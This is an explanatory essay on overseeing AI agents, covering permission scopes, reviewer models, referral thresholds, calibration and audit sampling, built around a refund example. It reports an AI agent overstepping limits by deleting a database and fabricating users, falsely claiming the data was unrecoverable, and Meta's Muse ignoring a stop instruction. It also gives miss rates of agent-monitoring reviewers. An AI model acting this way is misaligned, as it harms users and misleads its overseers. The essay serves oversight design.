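Better enforcement would not have helped here. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that a second program compares everything Muse does or sends with what the user has allowed. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* says this program, called Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. But Sentinel can compare a message only with the permission on record, so if that permission is broader than the user intended, the message passes. Meta also requires approval for every purchase, but Robb was selling,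 and a sale can go through as an ordinary reply.

The "always" setting does not explain everything that went wrong. The Los Angeles Times report adds that, for another item, Muse suggested Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, and Meta acknowledged that this was an error. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Cypriot article that draws on the Guardian, reports that Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test it, but Muse gave the address to five more people.

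If that report is right, his instruction in the chat did not withdraw the permission he had given in the settings. A user might expect it to, because telling a human assistant to stop is enough. TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* quotes another limit he set the same way, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." An agent that accepts such an instruction should either change the recorded permission and show the user the change, or tell the user that it hasn't changed anything.

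### When each step is allowed but the outcome is not

Replit offers an agent that builds software from a user's description. Huang, relaying a report in Fortune, describes an investor who used it to build a prototype on top of a database of business contacts and wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake users. It then falsely told him that the deleted data could not be recovered.

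Huang argues that each operation looked plausible on its own and none triggered a hard stop, but nothing checked whether the investor had meant to authorise the whole sequence. A log could list 47 approved steps without showing what they would lead to. On this account, the Replit case differs from Robb's, in which one permission was too broad from the start.

The incident only partly supports that argument. Deleting a thousand records is a recognisable kind of action, and a database that blocked deletions would have prevented it without any analysis of the sequence. Writing an instruction in capital letters may make a model more likely to follow it, but does not enforce it. Huang's essay also doesn't list the agent's steps, so readers cannot tell whether the harm built up gradually or came from one command that the software should have blocked.

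Refunds show more clearly how harm can build up. Suppose the agent may refund up to £50 per order, and one customer asks for a £45 refund on each of 20 orders. Each payment is within the limit, but together they come to £900, and the manager would want to see the claims before paying one person that much. Only a limit on combined payments would stop the agent.

Software can also check outcomes directly. Huang cites a Google DeepMind framework which proposes that a task be delegated only if its result can be verified automatically. By that standard the manager could not delegate refunds, because no program can verify that she would consider 10,000 decisions fair. But a program can verify that every payment matches a request, that no order has received two refunds and that total payments are close to last month's. These checks would miss many bad decisions, but they would catch some that look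 normal individually.

### Writing a narrower permission

Vuppala's article gives a small example of a narrow permission. Emily, an employee, asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant finds the right dashboard and shows her exactly what it will submit. Her confirmation creates a record that names the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The permission works once and expires if the agent doesn't use it. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

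The manager can't confirm 10,000 refunds like this, but she can restrict the whole batch in the same respects. Her permission might look like this:

| What it limits | Refund permission |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay or refuse a refund and write to the customer about it. Never close an account or edit an order. |
| Resource | Only the 10,000 requests in this batch and the orders they concern. |
| Recipient | Money goes only to the card used for the purchase, and messages only to the address on the order. |
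| Amount | Pay up to £50 per order without asking, and ask about anything larger. Stop when payments made without asking reach £150,000. |
| Number of cases | Pay one refund per order. Ask before paying a customer a fourth refund. Stop after 100 refusals under any one clause of the policy. |
| Expiry | The permission ends when the batch is finished or at 6 pm on Friday, whichever is earlier. |
| Reversibility | Hold each refusal for 24 hours before telling the customer. |

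With only the cap of £50 per order, the agent could pay out up to £500,000 across 10,000 orders. If the manager expects about £120,000 in ordinary refunds, a total limit of £150,000 leaves some room for a bad month and cuts the largest possible payout by 70%. In general, if each of N payments is capped at A and their total is capped at T, the agent can pay out at most the smaller of N × A and T.

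Limits on payments don't prevent wrong refusals. When the agent misread the 30-day clause, it refused 300 customers without spending any money or leaving its scope. The stop after 100 refusals under one clause would have alerted the manager before at least 200 of those customers were affected. Because of the 24-hour delay, she could also have reversed the first refusals before anyone heard about them. If the refusals turn out to be right, the stop takes only a few minutes of her time.

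The delay suits refusals because the shop can easily undo them until the customer knows. Card payments are harder to reverse, so they need limits on amount instead. Yan suggests a similar delay for reversible actions in general, with a short countdown in which the user can cancel before the agent acts.

An expiry date protects the person who grants a permission against changes she hasn't heard about. Without one, the agent could still settle requests in December under rules she wrote for a quiet week in June. Vuppala would also have the system recheck the facts just before it acts. If Emily has moved to another team since making her request, the process pauses even though someone has approved it.

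If the connection fails just after the payment system pays a refund, the agent may not receive confirmation and may request the refund again. In Vuppala's design, an identical second attempt returns the result of the first without creating another request. The shop's payment system needs the same feature, or an ordinary network fault may break the rule of one refund per order.

### A second model as the reviewer

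Some actions are too varied for rules like these. A programming agent may write thousands of different commands, and nobody can list in advance which ones the user would accept. Developers have therefore started to use a second model to decide whether to allow each risky action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how permission limits work in the company's programming agent. Ordinary rules apply first, and they let the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review, partly because programmers can inspect and undo such edits. A reviewing model checks the remaining actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass tends to block actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders those the first has flagged.

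The reviewer treats an action as authorised only if the user asked for it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation because that job may belong to someone else. A blocked agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and consults the user.

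Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. Adding the second pass cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised missed overreach to 17%, about nine of the 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

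Nobody has tested whether these rates hold for a refund agent. If they did, and 100 of the agent's 10,000 actions were overreach, the reviewer would stop 83 of those and let 17 through. It would also block about 40 of the 9,900 legitimate actions, so roughly one in three blocks would be a mistake.

OpenAI combines a reviewer with an enforced sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the system's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The system therefore seldom interrupts people, but these figures don't measure how many of the 713 approvals were right. In a separate test on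 artificial cases of overreach, the reviewer refused 90.3%.

Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. They also warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

Whether a reviewing model is good enough depends on how carefully a person would have done the job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and the figures come from the company that sells the product. Anthropic made automated review the default for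 most individual and team users in August 2026, but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The commands in that experiment were dangerous whatever the user wanted, but whether a £40 refund is harmless or wrong depends on what the manager has authorised. A reviewer of refunds would therefore have to judge consent, which Anthropic's reviewer got wrong in most of its misses on the 52 real cases.

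### An experiment with three designs

Yan compared approval of each action, automated review and standing rules with people who did not work in software. In August 2026, 113 adults in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

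- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group decided whether to allow or refuse each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight go ahead and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five necessary actions outside these categories ran automatically.

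| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions go ahead and reported feeling in control.

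The weak result for standing rules came mostly from "ask" rules, which left each decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let another 15 through, making 148 in all, and "never" rules blocked 31. The "allow" and "never" rules together therefore blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they decided, or 67%, which is a higher share than people blocked in any group. This only hints that firm rules work better, because the actions were few and came from people who had chosen such rules.

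"Ask" was often a sensible choice. Three of the categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "allow" would have let in unwanted actions and "never" would have blocked useful ones. The study's "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. For spending, a rule that named the purpose, such as "pay for transport I have asked for", would have separated the ride the user wanted from the insurance and the lounge pass. A limit on the amount would not have helped, because the ride cost more than either of them.

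The assistant never needed private information for the day's tasks, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it, 10 chose "never" and two chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never" and otherwise behaved the same, they would have blocked another 36 overreach actions. Their blocking rate would have risen from 40% to 54%, about the same as with automated review. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, because they had not yet seen what would come up that day.

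Some people also approved kinds of actions they had earlier said they would never allow. In 56 cases, a person in the standing-rules group had answered "never" when asked about an example action before the simulated day began, and later saw a prompt for the matching overreach action. They approved 24 of the 56. They may have had good reasons in context or just found it easier to agree, but Yan did not ask them why.

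### What the experiment leaves open

No real money or messages were at stake, and people may check a prompt more carefully when it concerns their own bank account. The day was also too short to show whether people improve their rules after a month of use, or whether writing rules is worth the time over hundreds of actions.

The experiment counted any action beyond the assigned tasks as "overreach", whether or not the user would have minded. Between 84% and 100% of the people who saw the prompt about calling the airport approved it, and many users would welcome such a call. Some of these people may therefore have changed their minds about the task rather than failed to supervise. But participants with standing rules had the highest approval rate for all seven actions, including reading private messages, which had a 74% approval rate with standing rules and 35% with per-action approval.

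The groups differed in when they made decisions, how many prompts they saw and which actions those prompts concerned, so the experiment can't show that writing rules makes people more lenient. People who had set rules may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check, or those who choose "ask" may be more willing to approve things in the first place. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone after the initial random assignment. Without them, the group had only 16 people, but the result was similar. Standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval and 19 points less than automated review.

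The test of automated review was also unusual. The reviewing model flagged all seven overreach actions, whereas Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of its real cases. But the model in Yan's experiment could not block any actions, and participants approved 46% of the overreach it sent them. Blocking all ten actions the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. Yan's figure for automated review therefore mostly reflects how people answered the prompts.

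### Choosing a design for each kind of action

Having a person approve each action works best when there are few actions and a mistake would be serious or permanent. It blocked the most overreach in Yan's experiment, and it is the only one of the three designs in which someone who knows the whole situation considers every action. The manager could reasonably use it for a £2,000 refund on a wedding order.

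Automated review is most useful when there are many actions and they vary too much for fixed rules. A model can check all 10,000 outgoing letters for accusations of lying, the last as carefully as the first. Automated review interrupts people much less than per-action approval does. But it is weak at judging what the user has consented to, so the manager should say explicitly what she has authorised.

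Standing rules suit actions for which the same answer is always right. No refund in the batch should go to a different card, and an enforced "never" prevents that for all 10,000 requests without prompting the user or relying on a model to judge consent. But people seem to find it hard to write rules that are both firm and narrow. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", while programmers often give very broad permission. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, and many of these rules would allow almost any command.

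The refund permission uses standing rules for cards, accounts and small payments, and leaves only larger payments and unusual customers to the manager, which may still be too much work for her. If a fifth of the requests are for more than £50, she would get 2,000 prompts, which would take her 100 hours at her usual pace. Yan suggests that software should show people which actions an "ask" rule would send back, and how often, before they choose it. For refunds, the software could test the rule on last month's requests. If the manager raised the threshold to £100 and only 500 requests exceeded it, she would need 25 hours, but the agent could then lose twice as much on a single wrong payment.

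## Which cases a person should review

A £50 threshold would refer 2,000 requests to the manager instead of letting the agent decide them, although the agent would probably decide most of them correctly. She would never see its mistakes on smaller requests. To choose better cases to refer, the shop needs to know how likely each decision is to be wrong as well as how much a mistake would cost.

### When a review is worth its cost

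Suppose the agent has a probability p of deciding a request wrongly, and a wrong decision costs the shop L. If the agent decides, the expected loss is p·L. If the manager decides instead, the shop pays r for her time and she makes a mistake with probability h, so the expected cost is r + h·L. Referral is cheaper when p·L is greater than r + h·L. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

p > r/L + h

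If a review costs £2, a mistake costs £50 and the manager is wrong 1% of the time, the agent should refer requests that it has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong. That threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake (0.04), plus the manager's error rate (0.01). A request with an 8% chance of error would cost £4 on average if the agent decided it and £2.50 if the manager did, so the agent should refer it.

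The rule goes back to Chow (1970), who studied how a pattern-recognition machine should balance errors against cases it declines to decide. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a version in which the machine should decline a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least the loss from declining. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, adds the reviewer's mistakes and arrives at a condition equivalent to the one above.

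The threshold falls as mistakes become more expensive, from 41% if a mistake costs £5 to 1.4% if it costs £500. If a mistake costs £2, the threshold is above 100%, so a review is never worth the money. The threshold never falls below h, however high the stakes, because there is no point in asking someone who is more likely to be wrong than the machine.

The manager may also be wrong more than 1% of the time. Suppose she changes her mind about 10 of 50 repeated requests, as in the earlier test of her consistency, and her standard has not changed. One of her two answers to each of those ten requests must be wrong, so at least 10 of her 100 answers are wrong. If she is that unreliable on the kind of request the agent refers, h is at least 10% and the threshold rises to 14%.

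Payments and refusals can have different thresholds for review. In the earlier example of a £30 claim, wrongly paying cost £30 and wrongly refusing an honest customer cost £90. With the same £2 review and an h of 1%, the agent should refer a payment if the chance that it is wrong is above 7.7%, and a refusal if that chance is above 3.2%. It would therefore pay claims that are at least 92.3% likely to be genuine, refuse those that are at most 3.2% likely to be genuine, and refer the rest.

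For each request, the agent needs only to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold set at a 20% chance of error. A machine that is more than 80% sure should then decide the case itself, whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

### Whether the stated chance of error is right

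A language model can attach "95% confident" to any answer, but the number is useful for referral only if about 95% of such answers are right. This property is called calibration, which Sheridan described as agreement between a model's beliefs and the truth. Chow's rule assumes that the machine knows the true probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are very inaccurate, and proposed using several thresholds instead of one.

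Suppose the agent's 400 errors fall like this:

| Agent's stated chance of error | Requests | Errors if the estimate were right | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 200 (2.5%) |
| 4% | 1,500 | 60 | 120 (8%) |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 80 (16%) |

With a 5% threshold, the agent refers only the 500 requests in the bottom row. It should also refer the 1,500 in the middle row, because they have an 8% chance of error, although the agent's estimate is 4%. Reviewing them would cost £3,000 and reduce the expected loss from £6,000 to £750, leaving the shop £2,250 better off. The shop doesn't need a better model for this. It can check a sample from each row, learn that an estimate of 4% means about 8%, and correct the estimates before applying the threshold.

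The expected calibration error is a common summary of such gaps. It is the average difference between stated and actual accuracy across the rows, weighted by the number of cases in each row. Here it is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 4, or 2 percentage points, which seems small even though 1,500 requests are on the wrong side of the threshold. Lonkar warns that the figure depends on how one groups the cases and can hide poor calibration in a subgroup, such as customers on an island.

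Confidence must also refer to the decision itself. The agent may be 99% sure that it has read the purchase date correctly and still wrongly refuse a customer, because the shop counts the time limit from delivery.

### Learning when to hand a case over

So far h, the manager's error rate, has been the same for every request, but the manager judges some kinds of request better than others. In learning to defer, a program uses past cases to estimate which kinds the person decides better than the machine, then uses that estimate to choose who decides each new case. Early work includes papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The referral condition becomes p(x) − h(x) > r/L, where p(x) and h(x) are the machine's and the manager's error rates on a case with facts x.

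For example, the agent might be wrong about 8% of leaking kettle cases and 6% of missing parcel cases. With a fixed 5% error threshold, it would refer both types to the manager. But if she knows little about kettles and is wrong about 10% of those cases, referring them costs money and adds errors. If she is wrong about only 0.5% of missing parcel cases, because she speaks to the courier every week, her error rate is 5.5 points lower than the agent's. That is more than the 4 points needed to cover the cost of her time, so the agent should refer the parcel cases and decide the kettle cases itself.

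Some methods train the model together with the rule that refers cases to a person. Others, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) explains, leave the model fixed and learn only when to refer a case. A shop that rents its model from another company would normally need the second kind.

Either way, the rule needs examples of the manager's decisions, and she normally decides only the cases the agent refers to her. If the agent confidently refuses honest islanders without referring them, she never has a chance to overrule it, so the rule can't learn to refer those cases. The shop can avoid this by also sending her a few requests picked at random from all of them, including those the agent is sure about.

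### When the reviewer runs out of time

The manager may not have time to review every request above the 5% threshold. Suppose 2,000 requests exceed it and she has time for 500. If every mistake costs £50, she should review the 500 with the highest chance of error. If the lowest chance among those 500 is 12%, her threshold has in effect risen from 5% to 12%, as it would if a review cost £5.50 instead of £2. If mistakes have different costs, she should rank the requests by (p − h)·L, the loss she can expect a review to prevent.

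A queue makes review more expensive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* counts the cost of keeping cases waiting as well as the cost of reviewing them, so a referral costs more when reviewers are busy. If the manager's queue is empty, the threshold for a £50 mistake is 5%. If a new referral would wait two days and the delay would cost £3 in lost goodwill, the threshold rises to 11%.

People also make more mistakes as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that the reviewer's accuracy changes with accumulated workload, and sets both an upper and a lower limit on the share of cases the person receives. If the manager's error rate rises from 1% to 4% during a long afternoon, the threshold should rise from 5% to 8%. The lower limit may also help reviewers keep their skill, since Bainbridge thought operators needed regular practice to do so.

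A larger shop has several reviewers with different strengths. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes learning each reviewer's strengths as cases arrive, while keeping each reviewer's load within a long-run limit. Without that limit, the reviewer who turned out to be best at disputed coats would get all of them.

These methods make better use of a reviewer's time, but they still depend on estimates of error. A shop that has never checked the manager's decisions, or the agent's, has no good estimate of p or h.

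### Referring by consequence

The shop can avoid relying on those estimates by sending a person every decision that would have a particular consequence. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies this idea to humanitarian aid. The system ranks households by need and builds a queue for human review within a budget, but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person judges the cases and can veto the system's choices.

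Nowak's reason is that automated targeting often leaves out people who qualify. In what Nowak calls the best published example, a programme in Togo ranked households using mobile-phone data and missed 53% of the eligible households in its rural evaluation.

The evidence for AllotNet is limited. Nowak tested it on an artificial population whose preferences were fixed in advance, and it passed all 16 planned checks, which shows that the model can recover preferences planted in the data. Nobody has trained it on real decisions, and the tests did not measure how people would treat the queue. If the money runs out halfway down the queue, the households below that point get nothing, although neither the system nor a person has rejected them. The rule protects them only if someone also looks at the bottom of the queue.

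In the shop, an equivalent rule would let the agent pay refunds but send every refusal to the manager. If the agent would refuse 2,000 of the 10,000 requests, reviewing those refusals would take her 100 hours at her usual pace. She would see all 300 refusals based on the misread 30-day clause, however certain the agent was. She would not see wrong payments before they went out, so the rule makes sense only if she minds wrong refusals much more than wrong payments.

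The same fact can need different treatment depending on its use. Lonkar cites a date that matters moderately in a search index but is critical when it determines a filing deadline. Similarly, a delivery date that is off by a day is harmless on a packing slip but can decide whether a customer gets a refund.

### Confident and wrong

The lost vanload shows why even well-calibrated confidence is not enough. The agent mistakes the 60 claims for fraud, refuses them, and estimates a 2% chance of error for each. Suppose it gives the same estimate for 3,000 decisions in all, including these, and exactly 60 of them are wrong. The estimate is then perfectly calibrated, even though all 60 errors are vanload claims.

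No threshold can separate these claims from the other 2,940 decisions, because the agent gives them all the same probability. With a threshold of 5% it refers none of the 3,000, and with a threshold of 1% it refers all of them, which would take 150 hours to review. Calibration describes the average over cases that look alike on record, and the vanload claims are distinguished by a phone call that nobody recorded. A more capable model with the same records would have the same problem.

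A misread instruction has the same effect. If the agent misreads the 30 days, with high confidence, as running from purchase, it has no reason to assign low confidence to any refusal under the clause, because each one then takes only simple arithmetic.

### What a random sample can show

A random sample can include these cases because the selection doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. Suppose the manager spends 15 hours reviewing 300 randomly chosen decisions out of the 10,000.

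Even if she finds no errors, the agent may have made some. With a true error rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 decisions is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the sample makes a rate above 1% unlikely but does not exclude 100 wrong decisions in the batch. After n checks without an error, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

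Proving that errors are very rare takes far more work. Lonkar calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% requires about 2,995 checks with no errors. A batch of 10,000 needs about 2,600 checks, which would still take the manager 130 hours.

If she finds 12 errors in the 300, her best estimate of the error rate is 4%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, or from 230 to 690 wrong decisions. She can conclude that the agent needs attention, but if last month's sample gave 5%, she can't tell whether this month's agent is better.

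These calculations assume that she picks each request separately. If she instead reviewed every request from one afternoon, many might come from the same delivery round or involve the same faulty product, and she would learn much less about the rest of the batch. Lonkar similarly warns against treating several invoices from one supplier's template as independent evidence.

A sample is better at measuring an overall rate than at finding a particular group of mistakes. Each request has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all of a group of 50 wrong decisions is 0.97 to the power of 50, or about 22%. The chance of missing all 60 vanload claims is 16%, and even a typical sample would include only one or two of them, which she might take for unrelated slips. The 30-day error is much easier to find because around nine of its 300 refusals would be in the sample, all with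 the same cause.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

The manager can improve her chances by dividing the batch into groups, called strata, and taking a separate random sample from each. Suppose the agent refused 2,000 requests and paid 8,000, and she reviews 150 of each. The table compares this with a simple sample of the same size:

| How she draws 300 requests | Chance of missing a group of 50 wrong refusals | Chance of missing a group of 50 wrong payments |
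|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole batch | 22% | 22% |
| 150 refusals and 150 payments | 2% | 39% |

She is now much more likely to find wrong refusals and less likely to find wrong payments, which is a good tradeoff if wrong refusals do more harm.

She has to correct for the uneven sampling when she estimates the total number of errors. If 12 of the 150 refusals and 3 of the 150 payments are wrong, the error rates are 8% and 2%, which means about 160 errors in each group and 320 in all. Dividing 15 errors by 300 requests would give 5%, or 500 errors, which is too high because refusals make up half of her sample but only a fifth of the batch.

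Strata can be much smaller than this. If the agent records which clause it used for each refusal, she can check a few refusals under every clause. Suppose it used the 30-day clause for 500 refusals and 300 of them were wrong. If she checked five of those 500 at random, there would be only a 1% chance that all five were correct. Sampling by clause works well for finding misread instructions, because one misreading usually causes many wrong decisions of the same kind.

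### Checking what the machine set aside

Lawyers review a random sample of the documents that a search or classifier has set aside as irrelevant. They call this an elusion test, and elusion is the share of those discarded documents that are relevant. Blair and Maron did much the same when they sampled documents outside the search results.

Suppose a review finds 8,000 relevant documents and discards 80,000 others. A lawyer reads 1,000 of the discarded documents at random and finds 10 relevant ones, so elusion is 1%. That suggests the review missed about 800 relevant documents, for a recall of 8,000 out of 8,800, or 91%. Because 10 is a small count, the true number missed could plausibly be from about 440 to 1,460, which would put recall between 85% and 95%.

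Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, can be misleadingly low when relevant documents are rare. If a review found 200 relevant documents and discarded 80,000 others, an elusion of 0.25% would mean that it missed another 200, and recall would be 50%. A lawyer could still truthfully report that 99.75% of the discarded documents were irrelevant. Anyone reporting elusion therefore also has to give the number of documents discarded and the number of relevant documents found.

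For the refund agent, the discarded pile is every request it decides without referring it to the manager. If she checked only the referred requests, she would learn how many of them deserved her attention, but nothing about the requests the agent should have referred and didn't.

### Grouping similar decisions and showing the odd ones

With random sampling, the manager checks one request at a time. A display that puts similar decisions side by side can let her see a pattern that no single request reveals. The same problem occurs on a small scale in text editors. Someone replacing a word throughout a document can confirm each replacement or accept them all at once, and Miller and Marshall (2004), in *Cluster-Based Find and Replace*, point out that both lead to mistakes. People who have to confirm hundreds of correct replacements start pressing "yes" without looking, while those who accept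 everything also change words they never meant to change. One of these mistakes apparently turned the Indian city of Amritsar into "AmriCzar" in a news report.

Miller had earlier worked with Brad Myers on outlier finding, in which the text editor highlights the matches that least resemble the others, since an unusual match is more likely to be a mistake. Miller and Marshall used nearly the same calculation to group matches with similar features, such as capital letters, neighbouring words and position on the page. The user can then accept a large group in one step and check the remaining matches individually.

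Miller and Marshall expected that grouping similar cases would make people both faster and more accurate. Their initial studies suggested that it may speed up some tasks but not improve accuracy. A group is safe to accept as a whole only if the same answer is right for every member, and similar wording does not guarantee that. People seemed to know this, because they opened every group to check for exceptions. They found lists of a group's shared features unhelpful, and either could not make sense of confidence ratings or thought the ratings just repeated the group's size. Miller and Marshall concluded that the best way to describe a group is to show its members.

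That result is a reason not to assume that the manager can approve 2,000 refunds by approving 20 groups. Groups may be more useful for spotting a shared mistake than for bulk approval. If the display showed her 60 refusals from the same four streets in one week, she would probably think of the courier's call at once. An outlier display would not help here, because the 60 claims look alike. It would be better at finding the one customer whose refund was ten times the price of the item. The shop could use both displays, and check random samples for errors that neither reveals.

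### How many agents one person can supervise

All of this assumes that the manager supervises one agent. If she runs several, she must also divide her attention among them, and researchers who study robots have a formula for the limit. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control effectively:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it going again. Suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the manager's time. While it runs, she can attend to five others for 4 minutes each, so the fan-out is NT/IT + 1 = 20/4 + 1, or 6 agents.

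Six is the number for a perfect supervisor and perfectly spaced requests. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of unmanned aircraft, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting. If two vehicles need help at once, one has to wait its turn. A vehicle may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. With waiting time WT, the formula becomes:

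FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits 6 minutes on average before the manager turns to it, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3 (20/10 + 1). When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in a simulation of operators who each supervised four aircraft, the predicted capacity dropped by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. Predicted capacity still dropped by 36% when the aircraft were so automated that operators only handled exceptions.

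Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast. They cite studies in which performance became much worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Six agents would keep the manager busy for all 24 minutes of each cycle. If she were busy for only 70% of the cycle, she would have just under 17 minutes, enough for four agents.

Interaction time grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. With more robots, the choice takes longer and there is more to recall. Beyond a certain number, extra robots no longer improve results and can worsen them if they keep demanding attention. Olsen and Wood also found that their first estimates of neglect time were too high because people who did not trust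 a robot stepped in before it got stuck, so they measured how long each robot actually worked between commands.

Warnings can shorten the wait, but only for problems the machine can detect. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes a test system in which a robot's button showed a warning when, for instance, the robot had reached its goal and needed a new task. No warning meant the robot was making satisfactory progress. That is reasonable for a robot in a maze, but an agent that is refusing refunds because it misread a clause would also show no warning.

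Recent evidence about language-model agents comes mainly from programmers. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at their own research organisation who ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. The developers missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was working on what. In Cummings and Mitchell's formula, the time before a developer notices a stalled agent counts as waiting. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, mentions in a post a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once but cannot really see from them what the agents are doing or how their work fits together.

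Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers plan the work, records what each agent has done and shows which agents need attention. In short tasks, 16 developers completed tickets (small units of programming work) at a 63% higher rate with the tool and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest. They reported spending less effort on tracking and switching less between tasks, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. With 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement, and it relied on developers' reports of control instead of measuring it.

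Studies of remote vehicles support the same conclusion. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which oversight got worse when one operator had to watch several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. The time available to intervene was one of the strongest predictors of whether the operator took over successfully, and often mattered more than experience. This favours measures such as the 24-hour hold on refusals, which gives the manager time to intervene. Even a quicker or more experienced supervisor would not have that time if refusals took effect instantly.

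A refund agent keeps working after it refers a request, so it can finish the batch in a day and leave the manager with a queue. If 2,000 requests exceed the 5% threshold and she can review them for 25 hours a week, she needs four weeks. She could raise the threshold until the queue fits into one week, but then more errors would go out. Lonkar proposes fixing the tolerable error rate and the review capacity in advance. If no threshold satisfies both, the system does not qualify to decide on its own, and nobody should relax the limits after seeing the errors. The shop would then have to find a second reviewer or slow the agent down to 2,500 requests a week. The slower agent would take four weeks to finish the batch instead of a day, while the manager would need twelve and a half weeks to do it all herself.

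## What a reviewer needs to see

When a request reaches the manager, she has to decide it from whatever is on her screen. She needs to know what she asked the agent to do, what will happen if she approves, and how the agent's earlier steps connect the two. Suppose a prompt reads "Pay £42 to the card ending 4417?" The amount is under her limit and the card matches the order. But the prompt doesn't show that five steps earlier, the agent mistakenly attached a damage report from a different order. If she approves, she will refund a coat that arrived in perfect condition.

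If the reviewer had the full record of the agent's steps, she could find the mistake by reading it, but people often agree with a machine after reading much less.

### Why people agree too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls commission and omission. The manager makes an error of commission if she follows the agent's recommendation to refuse an honest customer. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged receipt because the agent didn't flag it.

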